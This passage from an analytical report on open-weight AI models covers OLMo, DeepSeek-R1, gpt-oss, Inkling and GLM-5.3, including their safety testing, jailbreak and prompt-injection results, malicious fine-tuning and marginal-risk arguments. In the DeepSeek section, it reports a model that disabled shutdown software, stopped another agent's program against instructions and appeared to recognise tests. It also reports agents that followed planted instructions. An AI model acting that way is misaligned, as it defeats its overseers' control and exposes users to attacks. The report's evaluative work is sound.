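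The work on OLMo supports much of this. With only the weights, Matlin and colleagues could not have linked social reasoning to kinds of training text. Ai2 also reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested ways to fix it. But white-box access to open weights already lets outsiders study many of the causes of a model's behaviour inside the model, so Landay goes too far when he says they can only guess at them. He also wants universities to test new designs at large scale, which would require many chips as well as data. Stanford HAI is part of a university, so it has a stake in giving universities that role.

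### Cost, copyright and privacy

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took 56 days on 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million at market prices. This estimate leaves out most of the research behind the training recipe. Ai2 is a non-profit and depends on outside funding, including $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). A company that has to earn back its costs has less reason to publish a recipe its competitors could use.

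Copyright may be a bigger obstacle. argmin's *Open and Shut*, a commentary in favour of open models, describes the law on training data as confusing and unsettled. For example, scanning a printed book you've bought can count as fair use, while training on the e-book can break its licence. A developer that publishes its data makes it easier for copyright holders to find their work and sue. The commentary also points out that Ai2 generated some training text with Qwen and GPT-4, whose training data is secret, so researchers can read that text but can't trace it back to the data those models were trained on.

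Published data can also contain personal information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes such information easier to find, along with copyrighted and toxic text. When developers can't publish sensitive data, one option is Ai2's FlexOlmo, which lets organisations contribute to a shared model without pooling their data. Ai2 reports that a Danish project is building on it. This approach protects privacy, but outsiders can't inspect all the data.

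### How far behind are fully open models?

In late 2025, the best fully open models scored close to open-weight models of similar size. Ettinger and colleagues ran the tests, which included their own model.

| Model | Training data | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | Following instructions (IFBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
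| OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | Open | 78.1 | 57.5 | 83.3 | 80.1 | 68.1 |
| LLM360 K2-V2 70B | Open | 70.3 | 64.0 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 57.7 |
| Apertus 70B | Open | 0.1 | 27.9 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Withheld | 70.9 | 67.3 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | Withheld | 78.8 | 67.4 | 84.8 | 96.1 | 55.1 |

OLMo 3.1 beat Qwen 3 32B on seven of 16 tests and lost on the other nine. It was about 10 points behind on science and 7 on programming, but far ahead on one test of following instructions. Apertus did much worse, partly because it isn't trained to write out long reasoning. But its base model also trailed OLMo 3's, scoring 39.7 against 61.9 on maths.

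Openness may explain little of the remaining gap. Ai2 trained OLMo 3 on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3, so a larger training budget might have narrowed it. Legal limits on which data a developer can publish could still limit the performance of fully open models, and these scores don't show how much each factor contributes.

The gap with the leading open-weight models of 2026 is almost certainly much larger, but there seems to be no published test comparing them directly with OLMo. Stanford HAI lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max among the most powerful open-weight models and gives its size as 2.4 trillion parameters, 75 times that of the largest OLMo 3. In October 2026 Ai2 released new code for training large models, so it may be planning a larger model.

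## DeepSeek-R1: outside testing of a downloadable model

DeepSeek-R1 came with far less supporting material than OLMo 3, but it was much closer to the best models of its day. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released it in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before it answers. Outsiders have tested it heavily since, so it is a good case for checking the common claim that open models become safer because more people can examine them.

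### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released the weights of eight models. Two were its own large models, R1 and an experimental version called R1-Zero. The other six were smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Training one model on another's outputs like this is called distillation. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so many people could run only the smaller models themselves. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute R1 with almost no conditions.

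*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper released with the weights, reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's closed o1 model. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a maths competition, compared with 79.2 per cent for o1.

The paper also explained the training method. The model writes a group of answers to each maths or programming problem (16, according to a later version of the paper), and a program checks which are right. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, the right ones score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring ones. R1-Zero learned to reason through this training, without worked examples, and its score on the maths competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

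DeepSeek did not release the training data or the training code, and it said very little about safety. One stage of training rewarded harmless answers, but the paper had no section on safety and no results from safety tests. The closest thing to a safety result was DeepSeek's remark that R1 did worse than an older DeepSeek model on a Chinese test of factual knowledge because safety training had made it refuse some questions. R1 scored 63.7 per cent, and DeepSeek thought it could have scored over 70 per cent without that training.

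### The first outside work

Outsiders began testing R1 within days of its release. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, gave it 50 harmful requests in January 2025, using a jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals). Cisco reported that R1 blocked none of them.

Other groups tried to rebuild what DeepSeek had withheld. Hugging Face's Open R1 project published about 350,000 worked solutions and a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. A Berkeley project called TinyZero used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to check its own work on a number game, for about $30 of computing time. These projects are good evidence that the published methods work at a small scale, but they can't show what was in R1's training data. Open R1 also relied on R1 itself to produce its worked solutions.

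The weights also allowed research on the model's internals. In April 2025 Goodfire trained a tool that separates R1's internal numbers into patterns that people can label. One pattern was active when R1 dropped a line of reasoning and backtracked, and Goodfire could change how R1 reasoned by strengthening or weakening such patterns. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites this work as an example of the independent safety research that R1's release made possible on a near-frontier model. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same research on o1. OpenAI even withheld o1's full reasoning from users and showed them only a summary.

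### Peer review and the safety report

In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, which is otherwise critical, calls R1 the first widely recognised large language model to go through formal peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek responded to reviewers' comments by adding details about safety and the kinds of training data. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at Hugging Face and helped start Open R1, argued that outsiders would struggle to judge whether such systems are risky without a norm of sharing this much of the process.

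Guo and colleagues added a long safety report to the revised paper. They rate R1 by itself as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as safer when it runs behind DeepSeek's "risk control system", a filter on DeepSeek's own service. The filter compares each user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If there is a match, another DeepSeek model checks the exchange against 11 rules, and the service can then withdraw the answer. People who download R1 don't get this filter, but DeepSeek published the instructions it gives the checking model and advises companies that host R1 to build something similar.

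For one set of tests, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, about topics such as crime, discrimination and privacy. It then combined questions from this set with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o judged the answers, and DeepSeek reports that GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones in over 95 per cent of sampled cases.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions (%) | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks (%) | Refusals, with jailbreaks (%) |
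|---|---|---|---|
| R1, no filter | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

The comparison with GPT-4o holds only for questions without jailbreaks. With jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o, and more than twice as often as DeepSeek's own V3, which started from the same base model. DeepSeek's table shows this clearly, but the summary in the main paper omits it.

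The filter works very well by this measure, but it raised R1's refusals on plain questions from 5.6 to 27.3 per cent. DeepSeek says it prefers safe, informative answers to refusals.

Some of the harmful material was in R1's reasoning rather than its final answer. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without the filter scored 35 per cent for safety when the judge saw the reasoning and 58 per cent when it didn't. DeepSeek attributes R1's low scores on this test mainly to copyright, since R1 would readily write out song lyrics. That may explain the HarmBench scores, but it's hard to see how it could explain the jailbreak results on DeepSeek's own questions.

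The commentary on the *Nature* paper criticizes its limited safety evaluations, undisclosed training data and hard-to-reproduce results. Guo and colleagues warn that fine-tuning could compromise the protections in a public model, but the tests in the safety report cover R1 only as released. Prospective users therefore cannot learn from the report how easily someone could weaken those protections.

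A company could have a closed model peer reviewed by giving journal reviewers private access to it. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes DeepSeek as rare among AI companies in its willingness to let outside scientists examine its models for publication. Because R1's weights are open, people who weren't reviewers can also run the model and check the numbers themselves.

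### The US government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It tested R1, a May 2025 update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 against four US models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The US models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. All but gpt-oss are closed.

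NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best US model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. It solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. The largest gaps were in security. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives some of the detailed results.

| Test | DeepSeek (%) | US models (%) |
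|---|---|---|
| Answered harmful requests under a common jailbreak | 94 (R1-0528) | 8 |
| Tried to steal login codes after an attacker planted instructions | 37 (R1) | 4 |
| Repeated misleading Chinese state narratives, in English | 5 (V3.1) | 2–3 |
| Repeated misleading Chinese state narratives, in Chinese | 12 (V3.1) | 2–3 |
| Solved cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 40 (V3.1) | 74 (GPT-5) |

The login codes come from tests of prompt injection against agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most secure model, but agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading US models.

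The two groups are hard to compare because CAISI probably tested them differently. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights on local machines. This can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4 unless their owners handed over the weights, so CAISI probably used those models through the companies' services, which may have filters of their own. DeepSeek's own results with and without its filter show how much this could matter. Some of the gap between 94 and 8 per cent may therefore come from the services' filters rather than the models. Results for gpt-oss alone would help to settle this, because it also has open weights, but NIST's summary gives one figure for all the US models.

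CAISI tested the bare model, which is the right test for a company that plans to download R1 and run it without a filter. For someone using DeepSeek's own app, the jailbreak figure is probably much too high.

The political framing is harder to defend. Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But the only foreign models CAISI tested came from one Chinese company. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) likewise applies the findings to Chinese models in general. CAISI was also hardly neutral, since its instructions came from President Trump's AI Action Plan and its job includes helping to secure American leadership in AI.

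That doesn't make its measurements wrong. The jailbreak result is close to what DeepSeek had published in *Nature* two weeks earlier. Anyone who doubts the results can download the same models and repeat the public parts of the evaluation.

If CAISI ran the weights locally, DeepSeek's filter can't have produced the answers that repeated state narratives, so the tendency must be in the model. Outsiders can therefore remove it by retraining the model. In February 2025 the US search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

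### Testing a closed model from outside

Researchers who test a closed model need the company's permission, at least implicitly. Terms of service usually forbid users from bypassing safeguards or producing harmful content, and a safety test often has to do both. The company can suspend a researcher's account, or in principle sue. It can also change the model without telling anyone, so the next researcher may get different results from the same questions. Work like Goodfire's is impossible without the company's help, because outsiders can't access the model's internals.

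DeepSeek had trouble comparing R1 with closed models. It had difficulty using o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's capability scores from OpenAI's reports. It also couldn't separate its rivals' models from the filters around them. When a filter blocked a question in the public safety benchmarks, DeepSeek counted the result as a safe answer without knowing what the model would have said.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules on privacy and on reporting what they find. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Companies in ordinary computer security often make this promise, called a legal safe harbour. Since losing an account can also end a project, the proposal adds a technical safe harbour.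 Independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers in advance, or companies could offer a proper appeal to those they suspend.

One objection to the proposal is that attackers would pose as researchers. The proposal partly addresses this, because the promise covers only people who follow the rules and doesn't oblige a company to switch off its safeguards. But a company would still have to tell researchers from attackers by their early requests, which can look much the same.

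*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard form for researchers to report flaws, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and a shared centre that passes each report to everyone affected. The centre would be useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

Companies have taken up parts of this. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI offered rewards for jailbreaks that could defeat their safeguards against help with biological weapons. But they selected the participants and set narrow limits on what counted, so these programmes fall well short of a general promise to independent researchers. Both companies also give better access for testing to some outside organisations that they choose.

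A safe harbour matters less for R1, because researchers can run it on their own machines, where they have no account to lose, and the MIT licence doesn't restrict testing. But reporting flaws is harder. In ordinary software, a researcher tells the maker privately and waits for a patch before publishing. With R1, DeepSeek can fix its own service and its next model, but the warning also has to reach every company that hosts a copy or has built something on it, and no one has a full list of them. Delaying publication protects people only if the hosts hear about the flaw and act on it.

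### Were the flaws fixed?

The argument that a model is safer when more people examine it assumes that outsiders will find its flaws and that someone will then fix them. The first assumption clearly holds for R1, but the second looks much weaker.

| Flaw in R1 | Later DeepSeek models | People still running R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks produce harmful answers | R1-0528 still answered 94 per cent of requests in CAISI's test | Depend on whoever hosts R1 to add a filter |
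| Agents follow planted instructions | R1-0528 was better than R1, but still far behind US models | Can limit what an agent is allowed to do |
| Answers repeat state narratives | V3.1 still did this | Can switch to a retrained version |
| Reasoning contains harmful material | No comparable result published | Can hide the reasoning from users |

R1-0528 came out four months after Cisco's test, so DeepSeek had some time to respond to the early findings on jailbreaks. CAISI's results suggest that any attempt to do so had little success. CAISI's evaluation can't show whether DeepSeek responded to CAISI's findings, because DeepSeek had already released all three models.

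The later releases did not change the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded, so everything in the last column requires the user or host to know about the flaw and act on it.

Newer DeepSeek models seem safer in some respects. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests of how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios with blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* adds that it matched or came close to leading closed models in several areas. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and Fangcun develops safety products, so both have an interest in the story, but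 Fangcun says it took no money or free computing from DeepSeek.

The tests also found new problems. After a warning that software was about to shut it down, the model disabled that software in 39 per cent of tests. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, says these problems are common in large models rather than peculiar to DeepSeek. Because Fangcun studied the behaviour of agents, its results don't show whether DeepSeek has fixed R1's weakness to jailbreaks.

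Li also argues that open-weight models allow more outside scrutiny than closed ones, but Fangcun's study made little use of this. It tested the model through DeepSeek's public API, which gave it the same black-box access it would have had to a closed model. Models can often tell when they are being tested, a problem that Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. Fangcun warns that the model it studied often appeared to recognise tests and may behave differently in normal use. With the weights, researchers can at least look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test, and try to suppress them.

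DeepSeek doesn't seem to have published anything for its 2026 models as detailed as the R1 safety report it added for *Nature*, which came out eight months after the model's weights. It also didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about Fangcun's findings.

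## gpt-oss: safety testing before weights are published

DeepSeek's safety report on R1 came too late to influence the model's release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, before releasing them on 5 August 2025. It altered the larger model as an attacker might, measured how dangerous the altered model was, and considered the result in deciding to publish. Both models are now old, but few developers have reported a test of this kind. In 2026 the US company Thinking Machines used much the same argument to justify releasing a far larger model.

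### What could an attacker turn the model into?

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did well on ordinary safety tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it responded safely to 98 or 99 per cent of requests that used known jailbreaks, about the same as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. This figure is less useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because it describes only the released version, which attackers can modify. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss further and rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, the model refused almost none of them and kept its general ability.

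Testing before an open release therefore has to cover what the model could do after a capable person has altered it. That person could remove the model's refusals or make it better at something dangerous. The second change can also happen by accident if a company trains the model for ordinary work in biology or computer security. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, covers both changes under the name "malicious fine-tuning".

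The results of safety tests depend on how capable the attacker is. OpenAI assumed a skilled team with a good training system, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends that all developers state such assumptions before testing, since a result for one kind of attacker may not hold for another. It also quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who warned Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

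### The biology and cybersecurity tests

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI classes a model's capability in biology as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated its closed ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It could apply filters and monitoring to that model, but not to other people's copies of gpt-oss.

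For the biology tests, OpenAI removed the model's refusals, trained it further on biology and gave it a web browser. It then compared this version with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI used the expert scores in the table as yardsticks.

| Test | Expert score (%) | Altered gpt-oss and experts | Altered gpt-oss and o3 | Altered gpt-oss and open-weight models |
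|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20 | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80 | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54 | Below | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4 | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

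The one-point lead over o3 means little. OpenAI ran the study on a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the released version, o3 comes first on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a web browser.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system or cracks a code to find hidden text. On challenges for professionals, the altered model came within 3 points of o3, but its gain over the original gpt-oss was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI also set up five simulated computer networks, and no model completed an attack on any of them without help.

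OpenAI estimates that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention. Removing refusals made no difference to these results, because the original model never refused the tasks. It usually failed for more general reasons, such as wasting time or abandoning a good approach too early. Models have since become much better at this kind of work, so the cybersecurity results are the most dated part of the study.

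OpenAI didn't alter a version of gpt-oss to test for AI self-improvement, the third area in its framework, because it considered the model far from the High level in that area. It also admits that it may have underestimated the worst case in the other two areas. Its specialist training data was limited, its tools were simple, and it didn't try training the model on the hazardous biology data it had filtered out earlier.

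Even so, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. The study concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, without significantly advancing them.

### What the outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an account of reviewing OpenAI's methods. The other reviewers were SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The reviewers read an early draft, which contained results from an altered o4-mini rather than gpt-oss, and questioned the researchers. According to the model card, they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

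After METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI replaced a version of the test that had overstated the scores and retested all the models. It also added training data closer to that test, which made the simulated attack stronger.

METR's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study. METR says its conclusions did not change.

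The main unresolved issue was what counts as High. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it chose them. This is a serious gap, because o3 had already beaten experts on three of the four biology tests METR considered, all except ProtocolQA. The judgement that o3 is below High, and that a slightly weaker gpt-oss must be too, may therefore depend heavily on that one test.

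Outsiders can download gpt-oss and try to repeat the study, which they couldn't do with o3. They would still need to build the altered versions themselves, since OpenAI sensibly kept those private. Some of the biology questions are also private.

### The argument for release

OpenAI's reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. Attackers can remove a model's refusals, so the altered version is the one to assess.
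2. The altered gpt-oss is weaker than o3 on most tests, and o3 is below High.
3. Attackers can already download other models that do about as well on most of the biology tests.
4. Withholding gpt-oss would therefore deny them very little.
5. Publishing it would help many other people, so the benefits outweigh the small added risk.

The marginal-risk argument depends mainly on the comparison with existing models. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models, so they are probably more dangerous than their scores suggest, which strengthens the case for release. But gpt-oss was clearly better than all three at troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures, even before OpenAI altered it.

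The scores also don't reflect how easy a model is to run. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, while R1 needs far more than either. Two models with the same score can add different amounts of risk if many more people can run one of them. OpenAI lists ease of use among the factors it didn't measure.

The benefits are even harder to measure. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that open-weight models can reduce the risk of people losing control of AI, because researchers outside the companies can fine-tune them and study their internals. It adds that they may speed up AI progress in general, which could increase the same risk. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning that gpt-oss writes out, so that researchers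 could study whether monitoring this reasoning catches misbehaviour. The study leaves aside OpenAI's commercial reasons for publishing an open-weight model.

### A baseline that rises with every release

When a new model's risk is judged against that of models already available, each stronger release makes the test easier to pass. This happened while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. OpenAI first used R1-0528 as the main open-weight comparison, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss was generally ahead. After Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and most of the lead disappeared, although gpt-oss was no less dangerous than before.

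OpenAI was right to update the comparison, since attackers could download the new models too. But the update shows that a model's added risk can fall from noticeable to almost none because competitors published their models first.

An invented example shows where this can lead. Suppose every developer uses the same test of dangerous skills, and experts agree that a score of 50 or more means serious danger. The best open-weight model scores 40. Each developer's rule allows it to publish a model that scores up to 3 points above the best one already out.

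| Release | Best existing score | New score | Added by this release | Added since the start | Passes the 3-point rule? | Below 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 43 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 43 | 46 | 3 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 46 | 49 | 3 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | 49 | 52 | 3 | 12 | Yes | No |

All four developers follow the rule, and together they take open-weight models past the danger level. If they had compared every release with the original score of 40, the second would have failed. A fixed ceiling of 50 would have stopped the fourth. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because some of OpenAI's results had margins of several points, so a 3-point step might not show up.

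OpenAI gives the same warning in its study and recommends that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. It followed this advice by checking gpt-oss against its High threshold, so the objection applies less to gpt-oss than to a release that passes only the comparison with rivals. However, an absolute threshold is useful only if the company doesn't change it, and outsiders can't check that while OpenAI keeps its thresholds private.

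*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use. This modest remedy wouldn't stop the fourth release in the example, but it would make clear that "3 points" and "12 points" describe the same model.

A blunter objection is that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse your own. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a biology lab with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. That risk wouldn't become acceptable because another lab was equally careless.

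The moral point is fair, but the analogy is poor for deliberate misuse. A second such lab would nearly double the monthly risk, to 1.99 per cent, if the labs' accidents are independent, whereas a second model with the same skills may give an attacker almost nothing that the first didn't. The analogy works better for accidental harm from models. GovAI points out that harm from bad health advice, for example, tends to grow with the number of users, so another flawed model can add to the total even if its rivals have the same flaw.

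### Inkling: is the world ready for the model?

Thinking Machines, led by Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, puts it at 975 billion parameters, about eight times the size of the larger gpt-oss model. It works with images and audio as well as text. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company decided to publish it. The decision depended on whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem around it is ready, meaning for instance that organisations can patch their systems and catch attacks in time.

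The question about readiness is a useful addition to OpenAI's study, which mentions society's defences only as something to invest in for the future. On Thinking Machines' view, a model that is too risky today could become safe to publish once defences improve. That is a much better reason for a later release than competitors having published something equally dangerous.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests on Inkling and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and FAR.AI tested for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, such as scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. It reports that none of this testing revealed a material risk beyond that of existing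 open-weight models.

Thinking Machines provided less evidence for Inkling than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Its post gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparisons were. Willison found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from US AI companies. Thinking Machines describes fine-tuning that removed Inkling's refusals, but the post doesn't mention further training to make the model better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI's study included.

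Thinking Machines also relied mainly on comparison with other open-weight models and named no absolute ceiling, so the objection about rising baselines applies more strongly to Inkling than to gpt-oss. The company says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It hasn't settled how to measure readiness or what evidence should stop a release, though it plans to publish more detail.

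#### Opening access in stages

Thinking Machines wants future releases to widen access gradually. A few users might get API access first, so that defenders can look for weaknesses and fix them before the public gets the model. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's computers, and vetted safety researchers could get white-box access. Monitored public access would show how people misuse the model while the company can still intervene. The company would release the weights last, and only if the evidence from earlier stages supported doing so.

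Fine-tuning on the company's computers is a middle stage in which users can adapt the model, while the company keeps the weights and can cut off abusers. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this approach because it runs Tinker, a service that offers it.

Inkling skipped most of these stages. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights were available at launch and that the model could already be fine-tuned on Tinker. Thinking Machines held back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* confirms that it later released them. Z.ai followed the plan more closely when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3.

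#### Separating dangerous skills from general ability

Staged access provides extra time, but it doesn't make the weights safer once they are published. Thinking Machines hopes to make them safer by separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. The company suspects, as Deep Ignorance also suggests, that much hazardous knowledge of biology comes from particular documents, which developers could leave out of the training data.

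The Deep Ignorance results support the idea, but OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data hadn't been cut in the same way. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can learn a lot from the half that remains. Thinking Machines also concedes that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the developer removed.

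Harmful cybersecurity skills may be harder to separate from useful ones, because a model that can find a flaw to fix it can probably also find one to exploit it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit these harmful skills.

### Which safeguards survive publication

Filtering training data appeals to developers of open-weight models partly because most other safeguards are easy to remove. The table draws on the evidence review in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

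| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring and trained refusals | Anyone running their own copy can avoid or remove them |
| Unlearning and training to resist tampering | Independent testers have undone even the best methods within several hundred training steps |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | This lasts longest, at least for whole fields of science, but users can supply the missing material |
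| Watermarks, hidden signals that identify a model or its output | Fine-tuning or merging with another model can make them undetectable |

Altered copies of gpt-oss appeared after its release, as they have for many other open-weight models. OpenAI had expected this, so it tested an altered version before releasing the weights.

Even the more durable safeguards only make misuse harder. A model may resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but those steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has established how much it would slow a determined attacker.

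*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* sets out 16 research problems that follow from this, several of which concern better tests. OpenAI's study relied mainly on fine-tuning, but people can also weaken a model's safeguards by deleting some of its weights, compressing it or merging it with another model. Researchers don't yet know which of these attacks a developer needs to try before release and which would be redundant.

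A developer could put most of a model on users' computers and keep the rest on its own computers, but attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part. After a model is released, tracing altered copies back to the original would help researchers see how it spreads. With current methods, doing this for every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and it still wouldn't handle models made by merging several others.

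Companies have limited incentives to work on safeguards for open weights, since these safeguards are expensive to develop and will only ever be partly effective. Among ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, gpt-oss was the only one whose developer reported testing a tampered version. None of the ten developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering.

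## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: similar cyber capability, two kinds of release

OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because the model was weaker than closed models already on sale. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, is a harder case. In one of Anthropic's tests, it produced working cyberattacks about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders four months earlier for fear of misuse. Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3 after about two weeks of extra safety checks.

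Both models can find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use, and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. Defenders want both skills because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and needs fixing soon. Attackers want them too, so a developer can't easily help one group without helping the other.

### How the companies released the two models

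Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company withheld the model from commercial release and instead launched Project Glasswing, a programme for using it in defence (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, give Anthropic's reasons. They call Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself from start to finish. AI was improving so fast that Anthropic expected many other models to gain the same ability, and it wanted to give trusted defenders a head start.

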